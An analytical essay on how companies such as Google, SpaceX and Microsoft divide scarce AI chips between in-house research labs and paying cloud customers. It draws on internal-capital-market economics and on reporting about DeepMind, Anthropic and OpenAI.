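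Musk appears to have thought in these terms. He described the original Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He wrote in a post that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce (Reuters, in The Standard, *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*). The investor prospectus, excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), mentioned the 90-day exit but gave the monthly fee through May 2029. Musk was describing the deal after the fact, when it suited him to present SpaceX as a lab that might want its chips back. Whatever SpaceX's original motive was, the 90-day exit in the prospectus lets it reclaim the chips.

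### The case that a parent will underfund its lab

One argument is that a parent which sells compute will give its lab too little. The company cannot get many more chips this year, so each one it rents out is one its researchers do not have. Rent is certain and arrives every month, while the returns on research are uncertain and may take years. Investors and boards judge managers on results they can measure, such as rent. On this argument, managers will rent out some chips that would have been worth more to the company in research.

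Kan, Brookhart and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) made a version of this argument about Google in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. Some Google researchers say they cannot get enough of the chips that the company's cloud division sells. Kan and colleagues wrote that Meta and SpaceX could earn good rents on spare capacity and still take it back for research, but that Google had sold enormous amounts to Gemini's competitors on long contracts, with no hope of returning it to DeepMind. They attributed this to a lack of conviction about AI. Their complaint is partly that Google gave up the option to take the capacity back, so it could be right even if every lease was profitable when Google signed it.

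A company should value a late and uncertain payoff less than money next month, so the certainty of rent does not by itself show that a lab gets too little compute. Showing that would require a reason why managers discount research more than they should. Economists have looked for such reasons in internal capital markets, which is their term for how a company divides money among its divisions.

A shortage of chips does not necessarily hurt research. Jeremy Stein, in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), modelled a headquarters that cannot raise as much money as its divisions could use. A bank can only decide whether to lend to a project, but a headquarters can take money from one division and give it to another, which Stein called "winner-picking". Even a chief executive who mainly wants to run a bigger company has reason to pick well, because a given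 budget then produces more. On this account, a shortage makes a good headquarters allocate chips more carefully, and research will get plenty if that is their best use.

Stein's model also explains why choosing between research and rent is unusually hard. He found that headquarters may do better when it oversees a small set of similar projects, because its mistakes about them tend to run in the same direction. A chief executive who overrates every AI experiment by 30 per cent can still rank them correctly. But if she compares an experiment with a lease, whose rent she knows exactly, her error affects just one side of the comparison, and she will give the lab too many chips. The lab gets too few only if she underrates research, and neither error is more likely in the model.

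A single company's supply of chips is also less fixed than the whole industry's. In December 2026 Musk was trying to rent chips to run SpaceX's Grok model for users, so that all the unleased capacity in its Colossus 2 data centre could go to training, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次"环比下跌"，需求崩了吗？* (2026). A company that can do this can give its lab more compute without taking capacity back from a tenant. It still has to find suitable chips, and Musk would consider only the latest Nvidia systems that were already switched on.

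Rent is also less certain than the argument assumes. SpaceX's two big leases had a combined headline value of about $75 billion, but the agreements it signed in the second quarter of 2026 included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Then prices fell and Anthropic declined to renew its lease on the H200s. Rent is predictable for the next quarter or two, which may well be the period that matters most to a manager with a quarterly target.

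Research sometimes brings in revenue quickly, since a company can start selling a new flagship model within months of training it. A company can also cut its losses on a failing experiment. If the 5,000-chip project looks hopeless after one month, ending it then would lose about $42 million in rent instead of $125 million. Estimates that assume every project runs for its full length therefore overstate the cost of research.

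The remaining step, that managers favour what they can measure, seems sound for the head of a cloud division, who answers for a published revenue figure. But someone more senior usually divides the chips, and a chief executive also answers for the quality of the company's models. The bias would affect the final decision only if the cloud division won more chips than its prospects justify, which it might do by lobbying. In *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (1992), Margaret Meyer, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled employees who try to sway headquarters to protect their own positions. Those in units with poor prospects try hardest, since they have the most to lose. In the model, headquarters expects this and discounts what it hears, so lobbying hurts the company mainly by taking up employees' time. A lab that exaggerates its next breakthrough and a cloud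 chief who exaggerates his order book could thus waste each other's time without much changing how the chips are divided.

In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein show how managers' efforts to improve their bargaining position can distort the way a company divides investment among its divisions. A manager can strengthen her position by spending time on activities such as looking for another job. If she runs a weak division, she gives up less useful work by doing this, so she does more of it, and headquarters has to offer her more to stay. The chief executive is also an employee, answerable to shareholders, and may prefer to compensate her with a larger investment budget instead of cash. Weak divisions then get too much investment and strong ones too little, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of socialism.

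Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales reached a similar result by different reasoning in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, a division can choose the investment that is best for the company, though other divisions may then claim part of the proceeds, or a poorer investment whose proceeds are easier to keep. Headquarters cannot credibly promise how it will share the gains later, so it moves money towards weaker divisions beforehand to make cooperation more attractive. The more the divisions differ, the more money is misallocated. Data on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993 fitted this prediction. Toni Whited disputed this kind of evidence in *Is It Inefficient Investment That Causes the Diversification Discount?* (2001). She argued that researchers had measured divisions' investment opportunities badly, and she found no sign of misallocation after correcting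 for the error.

In these models, a "weak" division is one with poorer uses for the next dollar, whatever it earns now. The lab is therefore the strong division if one more chip is worth more there than with a tenant. The models predict that the lab will get too little compute in that case, and too much if the tenant's rent is worth more. This supports the claim that companies even out their budgets, but not the claim that they have a standing bias against research. Researchers' excellent outside offers are at least one reason to expect the error to favour them. Anna Goldie's account of being offered more compute to stay at Google is very close to the bargain that Scharfstein and Stein describe. All of these papers are about money, however, and a division that gets too little cash can sometimes find an outside investor, while a lab inside Google cannot obtain its own TPUs that way.

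### Kurian's case for selling

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, says it is an "overly simplistic view" that a chip sold is simply a chip lost to research. In April 2026 the analyst Ben Thompson asked him, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, whether it was still a win for Google if Anthropic took business from Gemini. Kurian replied that revenue from other labs using Google's chips helps fund Google's own research and development, and that selling in volume gets Google better terms from its suppliers. When Google sells whole TPU systems for use in other companies' buildings, the cash also comes in differently than when it builds more capacity of its own, so it can afford to do more in total.

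Over several years, renting out a lab's chips can leave the lab with more compute than keeping them. A GPU rented out on the terms of Google's SpaceX lease earns about $100,000 a year. Suppose that, after running costs, this is enough to buy and install one new chip. A parent could then rent out one of its lab's chips for a year and return it with a second. By the end of the next year, the lab would have had as many chip-hours as if it had kept the original chip, and after that it would have more.

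Renting out a chip now can support more research later only if the parent spends the rent on the lab, which people who worry about underfunding doubt it will do. The parent must also be able to buy another chip. When memory and packaging limit production, more money mostly raises prices, although a large and steady customer may get a bigger share of the supply. The research must also be worth as much a year later, which is doubtful if a rival is working on the same idea. Even if these conditions hold, renting out chips doesn't help a team that needs them this quarter.

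The case for renting out chips is stronger for a company short of cash. SpaceX's AI business made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, even with $1.6 billion of revenue from its new cloud agreements, according to SiliconANGLE. Without tenants it might have lost more than twice as much, and it would have struggled to keep buying chips at the same rate. Google earns far more from its other businesses, so Kurian would have to show that the cloud revenue changes what DeepMind gets. He gave no figure for that in the interview.

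Kurian also argued that because people use chat systems mostly in the daytime, a company that built TPUs only for itself would have idle ones at night. Google can sell that time cheaply at short notice. However, researchers can also use idle chips at night, and Google already lends training teams the chips it holds for surges in traffic through an internal market, so selling night-time capacity brings in extra revenue only to the extent that the lab has nothing worth running on it.

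Stratechery also quotes Kurian as saying that his team builds the infrastructure for all of Alphabet and runs the cloud business. He therefore has a better view of the trade-off than almost anyone, but he also has an obvious interest in the answer and is well placed to argue for his side. He acknowledged that there is "always a shortage", and said that he and other executives settle the balance in regular meetings with Sundar Pichai.

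### If rents doubled overnight

The company in the earlier example has four blocks of 5,000 chips, three used for research and one rented to a tenant. If the market rent doubles from $125 million a block to $250 million, the rule seems to require the lab to give up its third block, which is worth $160 million in research. The company would gain $90 million a quarter, and the lab would shrink from 15,000 chips to 10,000.

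Whether the lab should shrink depends on why the rent doubled. If a fire closed a memory factory, the research might be worth about the same as before, and the lab should shrink. But if customers have found that they can do much more with AI and will pay more for it, better models are worth more too. If the value of the research also doubles, the third block is worth $320 million and should stay with the lab, while the fourth is worth $180 million and should stay with the tenant.

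It also depends on how long the higher rent will last. Suppose that stopping the work on the third block and restarting it later would cost $100 million, because researchers would leave and half-finished experiments would become outdated. The disruption would be worthwhile if the spike lasted two quarters, since the company would gain $180 million, but not if it lasted only one. The tenant in the fourth block may keep paying the old rent for years, in which case the company would gain nothing there from the rise.

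The estimate of what the research is worth will probably change more slowly than the rent, which everyone in the company learns the morning it changes. After a rise in rents, the lab looks too big until somebody revises the estimate, even if it is the right size. After a fall like November's, it looks too small, and that would be a good time for its director to ask for more chips.

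## A claim through ownership: Google DeepMind and Google Cloud

Google DeepMind gets its chips because Google owns it, so it does not have to find customers or investors before it trains a model. By Epoch AI's central estimate, DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic had to pay for its capacity out of revenue and money it had raised.

The drawback is that Google can change the lab's allotment whenever it likes. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said at an investor conference in March 2026 that Google estimates what it will gain from the compute it gives each business, checks the results often, and asks whether it should reallocate (Alphabet, 2026). She called the freedom to move capacity to where it is needed "incredibly important". Unlike a customer, DeepMind has no contract to enforce if Google moves its chips elsewhere, so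 its managers can only try to persuade Sundar Pichai.

This matters most when chips arrive late. Suppose Google expects 1,000 new chips. It has promised 500 to cloud customers under contract, and it plans to give 300 to DeepMind and 200 to Search and other products. If only 900 arrive, the customers still get their 500, because Pichai believes Google must keep its commitments to them. DeepMind and the products have 400 chips between them instead of 500, and Google's executives decide how to divide them. DeepMind might lose 100 chips or none. If 100 extra chips arrive early, DeepMind could have them all the same day without anyone negotiating a price.

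A rival with a contract can therefore have a firmer claim on Google's chips than Google's own lab. DeepMind's claim rests on Google's need for its work. Gemini runs inside Search, the Gemini app and Google's cloud products, and Bloomberg quotes Pichai as saying that leaders make sure the lab can build cutting-edge models "because it's a foundation for everything we do". This gives Google a much stronger reason to provide chips for the next Gemini than for research with no product in view.

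### Purchase, independence bid and merger

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Compute does not seem to have caused conflict in the early years. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, told Bloomberg that he had plenty of compute.

According to its UK accounts, DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, the same year another Alphabet company wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2020 DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million on revenue of £826 million, which came from research it did for other parts of Alphabet. Alphabet therefore paid for whatever computing the lab used, first as its lender and then as its customer. The 2020 profit does not mean that DeepMind could have afforded its own chips, because its income depended on what Alphabet chose to buy.

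The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had nonetheless spent years seeking a legal structure more independent of Google, partly on the grounds that a single company should not control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Outside Google's control, DeepMind would have needed either a formal right to Google's chips or another supplier, and something to offer in return. Instead, it remained under Google's control and kept its access to the chips, with Google deciding how much access it got.

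By early 2023, after ChatGPT's success, dividing chips between two labs had become a problem in itself. Google Brain, the company's research lab in California, and DeepMind were both working on large language models. Jeff Dean, who co-founded Brain, later said in an interview that he had written a one-page memo arguing that Google was fragmenting its researchers and its compute. Two training runs on 10,000 chips each cannot do what one run on 20,000 can, and both labs were using chips to learn many of the same lessons. Pichai merged the labs that April and said that Google's computational resources would back the combined team. A year later he moved the remaining model-building teams in Google Research into DeepMind, partly to put the most compute-intensive work in one place.

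The merger of Brain and DeepMind replaced two competing claims on Google's chips with a single large one for Gemini. It also left researchers on other projects with less protection, because someone whose idea one lab had turned down could no longer hope to get chips from the other. Bloomberg describes the old DeepMind as the more top-down of the two labs and Brain as a place where researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision.

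The merger did not settle how much compute the combined lab would get, and Google Cloud was about to become a far more serious competitor for TPUs. Its backlog, or contracted work not yet counted as revenue, rose from $106 billion in mid-2025 to $514 billion a year later, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows*.

### Selling TPUs to a rival

The largest known buyer of Google's TPUs is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. Patel, Xie and Nishball reported in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that Anthropic was acquiring more than a gigawatt of TPUs and that Google had started selling them outright to several firms, as well as renting them out. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis, which published the report, puts the price of a gigawatt of TPU systems at about $35 billion.

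Later deals were much bigger. By May 2026, Google had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. The deal included five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years and up to a million seventh-generation chips, called Ironwood. A separate arrangement through Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, would give Anthropic another 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of the one gigawatt it was getting in 2026. Google is therefore both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Elad Gil, one of Pichai's interviewers on Cheeky Pint in April, put Google's existing stake at around 10 per cent.

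Meta, another rival, signed a TPU deal earlier in 2026. The Next Web gave no terms for it. Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give only a joint figure, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have committed to rent "many hundreds of thousands" of TPUs over six quarters, beyond the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents.

Rented TPUs usually sit in Google's data centres, and Google gets them back when the lease ends, but it permanently gives up any it sells. In its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Alphabet said it would begin delivering TPUs to the data centres of a select group of customers. Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian told Stratechery that these machines are identical to those in Google's cloud and that their chips come from the same global allocation.

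Whether a sale takes compute from DeepMind depends on what Google is short of. If Google has chips it cannot run because it lacks buildings or electricity, selling them takes nothing from the lab. But Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, that Google was putting large numbers of Nvidia GPUs in its data centres because it could not get enough TPUs manufactured to fill them. If he is right, Google had room in its own data centres for every TPU that went to another company's building.

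Patel says Google sold to Anthropic because Anthropic understood the coming shortage first. The two main people on Anthropic's compute team had come from Google, he said, and they negotiated the deal before Google realized how much capacity it would need itself. SemiAnalysis saw Google raise its TPU orders several times within six weeks early in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, and it was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC.

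Google's own demand then jumped as its image generator Nano Banana and its Gemini 3 model attracted a great many users, and its leaders went back to TSMC for more. According to Patel, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps add 5 to 10 per cent for 2026. He said people at DeepMind thought the sale was "insane", while Google Cloud and the company's executives had seen it differently.

Patel called this story a "narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and on the data centres that Anthropic had signed up for. Such data can date an order fairly well, but it cannot show what Google's executives expected when they placed it. He supports his account by noting that Gemini was earning almost nothing directly until the third quarter of 2025 and then reached a rate of $5 billion a year in the fourth, so cautious managers would have had little reason to order more chips for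 it in the summer. Pichai has since made a similar point, telling an interviewer in October 2026 that the surge in work by AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had not yet happened a year before.

If Patel's order of events is right, the 2025 sale probably took fewer chips from DeepMind at first than the number sold. Google ordered many of them because Anthropic wanted them, and without that demand it would have ordered fewer rather than giving the difference to DeepMind. DeepMind lost out a few months later, when Google wanted more TPUs and found that its rival had taken its place in the queue at TSMC. Google would have been much better off by December if it had ordered the same number in July and kept them, but that would have required foresight that Patel says it lacked.

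His explanation does not cover the later deals. When Ben Thompson interviewed Kurian for Stratechery on 15 April 2026, he described a new agreement between Anthropic, Broadcom and Google as a week old. By then, Pichai was telling Cheeky Pint that compute was "acutely constrained". Even if Google did not foresee the shortage in the summer of 2025, it knew about it in April 2026 and still promised Anthropic more chips. It must have judged the sale worthwhile, perhaps because, as Kurian argues, such revenue helps to pay for research.

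Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20 per cent of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic, not counting the chips it rents. They base the figure on supply-chain data, and Google has an obvious reason not to publish its own, but the estimate fits what the company has disclosed. They put the backlog of TPU system sales at over $150 billion, or about 29 per cent of the $514 billion total, which is consistent with Ashkenazi's statement in April that ordinary cloud contracts made up most of the backlog. Fierce Network reports that Google first booked revenue from TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of it to come in 2027.

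A fifth of shipments is a large share to sell to a competitor, but it won't necessarily leave Google's researchers with fewer chips. Suppose Google receives 100 TPUs one year, sells none and gives half to Cloud, which leaves 50 for all its other uses. The next year it receives 200, sells 40 to Anthropic and gives Cloud half of the remaining 160, which leaves 80. The share for other uses has fallen from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, but the number of chips has risen by 60 per cent. If shipments had grown by only a quarter, to 125, the other uses would have received 50 chips again, and DeepMind, Search and Google's other teams would still have wanted more.

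### Search, Cloud and the lab

That example gives Cloud half, which is close to what Google has disclosed for 2026. Ashkenazi told the March conference that about half or just over half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud that year. Everything else shares the remainder, including Search, YouTube, the Gemini app, Waymo's self-driving cars and DeepMind's research. She gave no figure for DeepMind.

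Cloud uses some of its half to serve Gemini to businesses. Customers calling the models directly used 16 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) a minute in the first quarter of 2026, up from 10 billion the quarter before. Kan and colleagues report that this reached 22 billion in the second quarter. This traffic helps the Gemini business, but it also occupies chips that could otherwise be used to train the next Gemini.

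Bloomberg reported in May that Google's search and cloud units were competing with its own researchers for TPUs. Current and former employees said that researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors", and that a speculative project was in a tough position when it competed with a paying customer. Google replied that it balances customers' needs against long-term research. This does not contradict the employees, who knew which projects had to wait but probably did not know the lab's total compute.

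Customers also could not get enough compute. The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* reported in April that Cloud's record first-quarter revenue would have been higher with more compute. In July, Ashkenazi told analysts that supply was still constrained and that demand was strong "both from external cloud customers as well as across the business", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, but the increase came too late to relieve the shortage that autumn.

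*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report from 28 June that Google had limited Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply as much capacity as Meta wanted. Google also limited other clients, but Meta was hit particularly hard. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Meta had asked its staff to use AI tokens more efficiently. Google and Meta declined to comment.

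Meta had been using Gemini to automate safety work, such as removing harmful posts and scams, because it performed better than Meta's own Llama models. Meta was already moving some of this work to Muse Spark, its newer model. The limits applied to Gemini as a service, which is separate from Meta's agreement to rent TPUs. They do not necessarily mean that Google broke a promise. The report described a gap between what Meta wanted and what Google could provide, and Google could have refused extra capacity while still meeting its commitments.

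The episode shows that even a customer as large as Meta could not count on getting everything it asked for from Google Cloud. It is weaker evidence about DeepMind, because the chips Meta did not get may have been training the next Gemini but may equally have been serving Search or another cloud customer.

Google's decision to rent chips from other companies is slightly more informative. In July, a month after it agreed to the SpaceX lease, Google told investors that it would use more third-party capacity in the third quarter as a temporary bridge, Converge Digest reported. Google could have met at least some of the demand without paying rent by taking chips from DeepMind. Its choice to pay SpaceX instead suggests that it highly valued the chips its own teams were using, though this doesn't show how many of them were DeepMind's.

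### The change of leadership in August

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running DeepMind, which he had led since co-founding it. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) set out the changes for staff. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Jeff Dean left at the same time to found a company with three other senior Google researchers.

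An owned lab's share of compute depends on persuading the parent company's chief executive, so a change in who makes the lab's case could matter a great deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that some DeepMind employees saw the change of leader as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit, noting that Hassabis had been the lab's chief executive while his successor was only a senior vice-president. Kurian still has the title of chief executive at Google Cloud.

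Other details in the same report suggest the opposite. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had handled Google's complicated internal politics successfully and had been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis. He might therefore win more chips for the lab than Hassabis, a Nobel laureate whose interests lay elsewhere. Pichai wrote in his memo of the need to "stay focused on the AI frontier", and a Google spokesperson said that the leadership change and Dean's departure were unrelated.

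Axios mentioned a delayed flagship model, the loss of senior researchers and staff anger over a Pentagon contract, but quoted nobody saying that Hassabis had lost an argument about compute. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, thought that Google needed to catch up in coding and that Hassabis cared more about other research directions, such as models that simulate the world. If that was the disagreement, the change of leadership might shift compute within DeepMind without changing Cloud's share.

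Dean's exit fits a pattern that Kan and colleagues had noticed. Leading researchers leave Google, raise billions of dollars from investors, who can include Google's own venture fund, and spend the money renting Nvidia GPUs from Google Cloud. These researchers used to depend on Google's goodwill for compute. Now they have to pay for it, but once they have signed a contract, Google cannot move their chips to a more urgent project.

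### Did Cloud win?

Two days after the August announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that Gemini and Google Cloud used to "desperately fight for compute allocation" and concluded from the announcement that Kurian had now clearly won. Further down, they wrote slightly more cautiously that he had "likely" won a major internal battle.

Their best evidence is the volume of TPUs promised to Anthropic and Meta, since Google can't easily take those chips back. Their other evidence is less convincing. They cite "poor compute allocation" as one reason to stop regarding DeepMind as a frontier lab, but don't say what the allocation was. They read the leadership change as a victory for Cloud, although Google didn't give that as the reason and there are other explanations. They also name bureaucracy, slowness and timidity as Google's real problem, but a lab with plenty of chips can have all of those problems.

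They also compare revenues. They predict that by the end of 2027 Google Cloud will be earning more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI, plus $120 billion from TPU sales, whereas Gemini was earning at a rate of $12 billion a year in mid-2026. This compares a forecast for Cloud with a current figure for Gemini, and it leaves out Gemini's value to Google's older businesses. Search advertising alone brought in about $60 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If Google thinks better models will protect that income, it has a strong reason to keep training them, even if they earn little directly.

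SemiAnalysis's August verdict is also in some tension with what its founder had said in March. Patel, who co-wrote the August article, told his interviewer that Google had become "absurdly AGI-pilled" since late 2025, meaning that it now took the prospect of human-level AI very seriously. He cited its purchase of an energy company, deposits on turbines and acquisition of land with power connections. In August, SemiAnalysis blamed Gemini's troubles on a fundamental lack of conviction. Both claims could be true if Google was eager to build data centres but meant much of the capacity for customers. In that case, its spending would not show whether the lab was winning or losing the competition for compute.

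On the Big Technology Podcast on 20 October, Pichai said that Google allocates compute to DeepMind's research and frontier models first and plans for its other businesses after that, according to EconoTimes. He described the choice as "forgoing short-term revenues". *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that he called having enough compute to stay at the frontier non-negotiable and said that Cloud was giving up revenue for it at any given moment.

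Pichai was responding to a view, by then common among investors, that smaller and cheaper models are good enough for most businesses, and that Google might do better to stop spending on frontier models and rent out all its TPUs at a high price. He agreed that developers can build good products on models short of the frontier, which are often faster and cheaper, and said that this is why Google offers its smaller Flash models. But he had three reasons for wanting Google to build frontier models as well.

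He argued that a company with the most advanced models sees new abilities before others do and has more time to prepare its products for them. Google also now uses its models to help build their successors, so a weak model would make the next one weaker too. And Google's developers had used its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to solve problems that earlier models could not. The second reason matters most for dividing up chips. If the effects compound, a lab that loses compute this year will have a worse tool for next year's research, and a cloud division that compares this quarter's rent with this quarter's results would overlook most of the loss. However, none of the three reasons implies a particular number of chips.

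Pichai decides how the chips are divided, so he knows far more than SemiAnalysis does. He also had good reasons to make that statement, because researchers were leaving and investors were wondering whether Google had given up on the frontier. EconoTimes noted that he did not estimate how much revenue Cloud was forgoing, how much capacity research received, or how many customers were affected.

Without those numbers, his statement is compatible with almost any division of the chips. If customers would rent every chip Google has, Cloud forgoes revenue whether DeepMind has half of them or 2 per cent. 龙 goes further than Pichai did, concluding that Google Cloud has been systematically shrinking the amount it rents out. But Cloud's revenue grew by 82 per cent in the year to the second quarter, and it could have grown more slowly than customers wanted without reducing the amount it rents out.

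"First call" also only sets an order of priority, so Pichai still has to decide how much compute is enough to stay at the frontier. He does not seem to think that researchers should have all they ask for. He told the podcast that some constraint is good for them because it pushes them towards more efficient methods, such as ones that use less memory. He had made the same point on Cheeky Pint in April, saying that "constraint inspires creativity". He may well be right, but this is also a convenient belief for Google when it has given chips to a customer instead of its researchers.

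Pichai's April statement that commitments to customers are sacrosanct is consistent with his October one if each applies at a different time. When Google plans its capacity, it can set aside what it expects DeepMind to need and let Cloud sell capacity from the rest. Once Cloud has signed contracts, those customers come first. Suppose that in 2025 Google planned for 1,000 chips in 2027, set aside 300 for DeepMind, sold 500 to Cloud customers and kept 200 for its own products. If a new training method meant that DeepMind could use 450 chips by 2027, it could try to get the extra 150 from the 200 kept for products but not from the 500 already sold, so it might fall short despite having had first call in the plan.

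Much of the capacity for 2027 already seems to be taken. Pichai said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get any. If DeepMind needs more than Google planned for, it will have to rely on chips meant for other Google products, new deliveries, or capacity rented from outside. The long contracts with Anthropic could hurt DeepMind most in that situation, which would be consistent with everything Pichai has said.

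Both sides may therefore be describing Google accurately, since one is looking at chips promised to others through 2027 and the other at whose needs come first when Google makes its plans. To judge which side has the stronger case, an outsider would need to know how much compute DeepMind has for research and training, excluding chips that serve finished models, and how that amount changes between 2026 and the end of 2027. They would need the figure in H100-equivalents and would have to compare it with the growth of Google's total supply, including the TPUs it sells.

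Suppose the total grows from 400 units to 1,000, and DeepMind's research compute starts at 100. If it reaches 250, the lab has kept its share and Cloud has not gained at its expense. If it reaches only 120, Kan and colleagues are right in substance, even if Google, before selling any chips, filled every request it had agreed to. At 180, the lab would have lost share while gaining 80 per cent more compute, and whether they were right would depend on how much the lab had asked for.

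Google certainly has this figure. Outsiders have only Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind, which includes compute for serving models as well as for research. The estimate's range is so wide that the lab's compute could double and still fall within it.

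## A claim through contract: OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI can hold Microsoft to the computing Microsoft has agreed to supply, but it has no claim to more. Google DeepMind has no agreement it could enforce against Google, though Google can give it extra chips at any time.

In its early years, OpenAI had no claim to more computing than its cloud contracts provided. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and ran its research on Amazon's cloud, which gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 it moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, paying $10 million for $60 million of computing, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work*. These figures come from documents in Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accuses the company of abandoning its original mission. GeekWire notes that the exhibits are a partial record selected to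 support Musk's case, though they include many of Microsoft's internal messages.

In August 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, asked Microsoft for far more computing to train software to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. He estimated the cost at about $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Microsoft refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

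### Exclusivity, 2019 to 2024

In July 2019, OpenAI gave up the freedom to do that by making Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the lab. OpenAI (2019) said that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power", and that it would rather license some of its technology through Microsoft than build a product to cover the cost. Microsoft (2019) announced that the two would build supercomputers together and that OpenAI would move its services to Azure. Neither company published how much computing OpenAI would get.

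In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend a large part of the investment they received on the investor's own cloud. The staff called this "circular spending". Their report drew on confidential documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

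If OpenAI spent $800 million of Microsoft's first $1 billion on Azure, and supplying that computing cost Microsoft $500 million, then Microsoft paid a net $700 million for its stake. This assumes the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If Microsoft could have sold the same computing to someone else for $800 million, the stake cost it the full $1 billion.

One cloud company in the FTC study saw little risk in building capacity for its partner. It wrote internally that if the partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it for its own work, and would at least recover what it had spent. The FTC staff withheld the company's name, so it may not have been Microsoft.

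OpenAI got an unusually strong claim on one machine. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built exclusively for OpenAI and said was among the five largest publicly known in the world. Beyond that, exclusivity mainly restricted OpenAI, which could not buy compute elsewhere. Exclusivity alone did not oblige Microsoft to supply all the compute OpenAI wanted.

The two companies extended the arrangement in January 2023, when Microsoft invested about $10 billion more. Microsoft (2023) said that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and services for developers, and OpenAI added that Microsoft would invest more in the supercomputers that trained OpenAI's models. That month Altman texted Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity". GeekWire reports that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried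 to sign up. ChatGPT was two months old and nobody had planned for its success, so the messages are poor evidence that Microsoft was withholding chips.

The complaints continued in 2024. In June, Microsoft arranged for OpenAI to use extra capacity at Oracle, a rival cloud provider. In October, The Information reported, in an article that FTC staff cite, that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. Microsoft had by then told investors that it was short of AI capacity, so it may have been unable to move faster. Either way, OpenAI's exclusivity agreement meant it needed Microsoft's consent to use another provider.

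### First refusal, and then no refusal

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). If Microsoft declined to supply additional capacity, OpenAI could buy it elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The change coincided with the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

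A right of first refusal still favours the company that holds it. A rival supplier could spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI and then lose the order to Microsoft. Because of that risk, rival suppliers might charge more or not bid at all.

Microsoft soon seemed to be turning down orders. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects in the United States and Europe totalling about two gigawatts. They attributed this largely to a decision not to support additional training for OpenAI, and reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its plans in some areas but would keep growing strongly everywhere.

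TD Cowen's analysts follow the leasing market closely, so they were likely to notice abandoned leases. Microsoft's reasons are harder to see from outside, but the analysts' explanation fits the January terms, which let Microsoft turn down OpenAI's largest and most expensive requests while still letting the lab get compute elsewhere. If the analysts were right, Microsoft may have regretted part of the pullback, because by January 2026 its chief financial officer was telling investors that demand exceeded supply.

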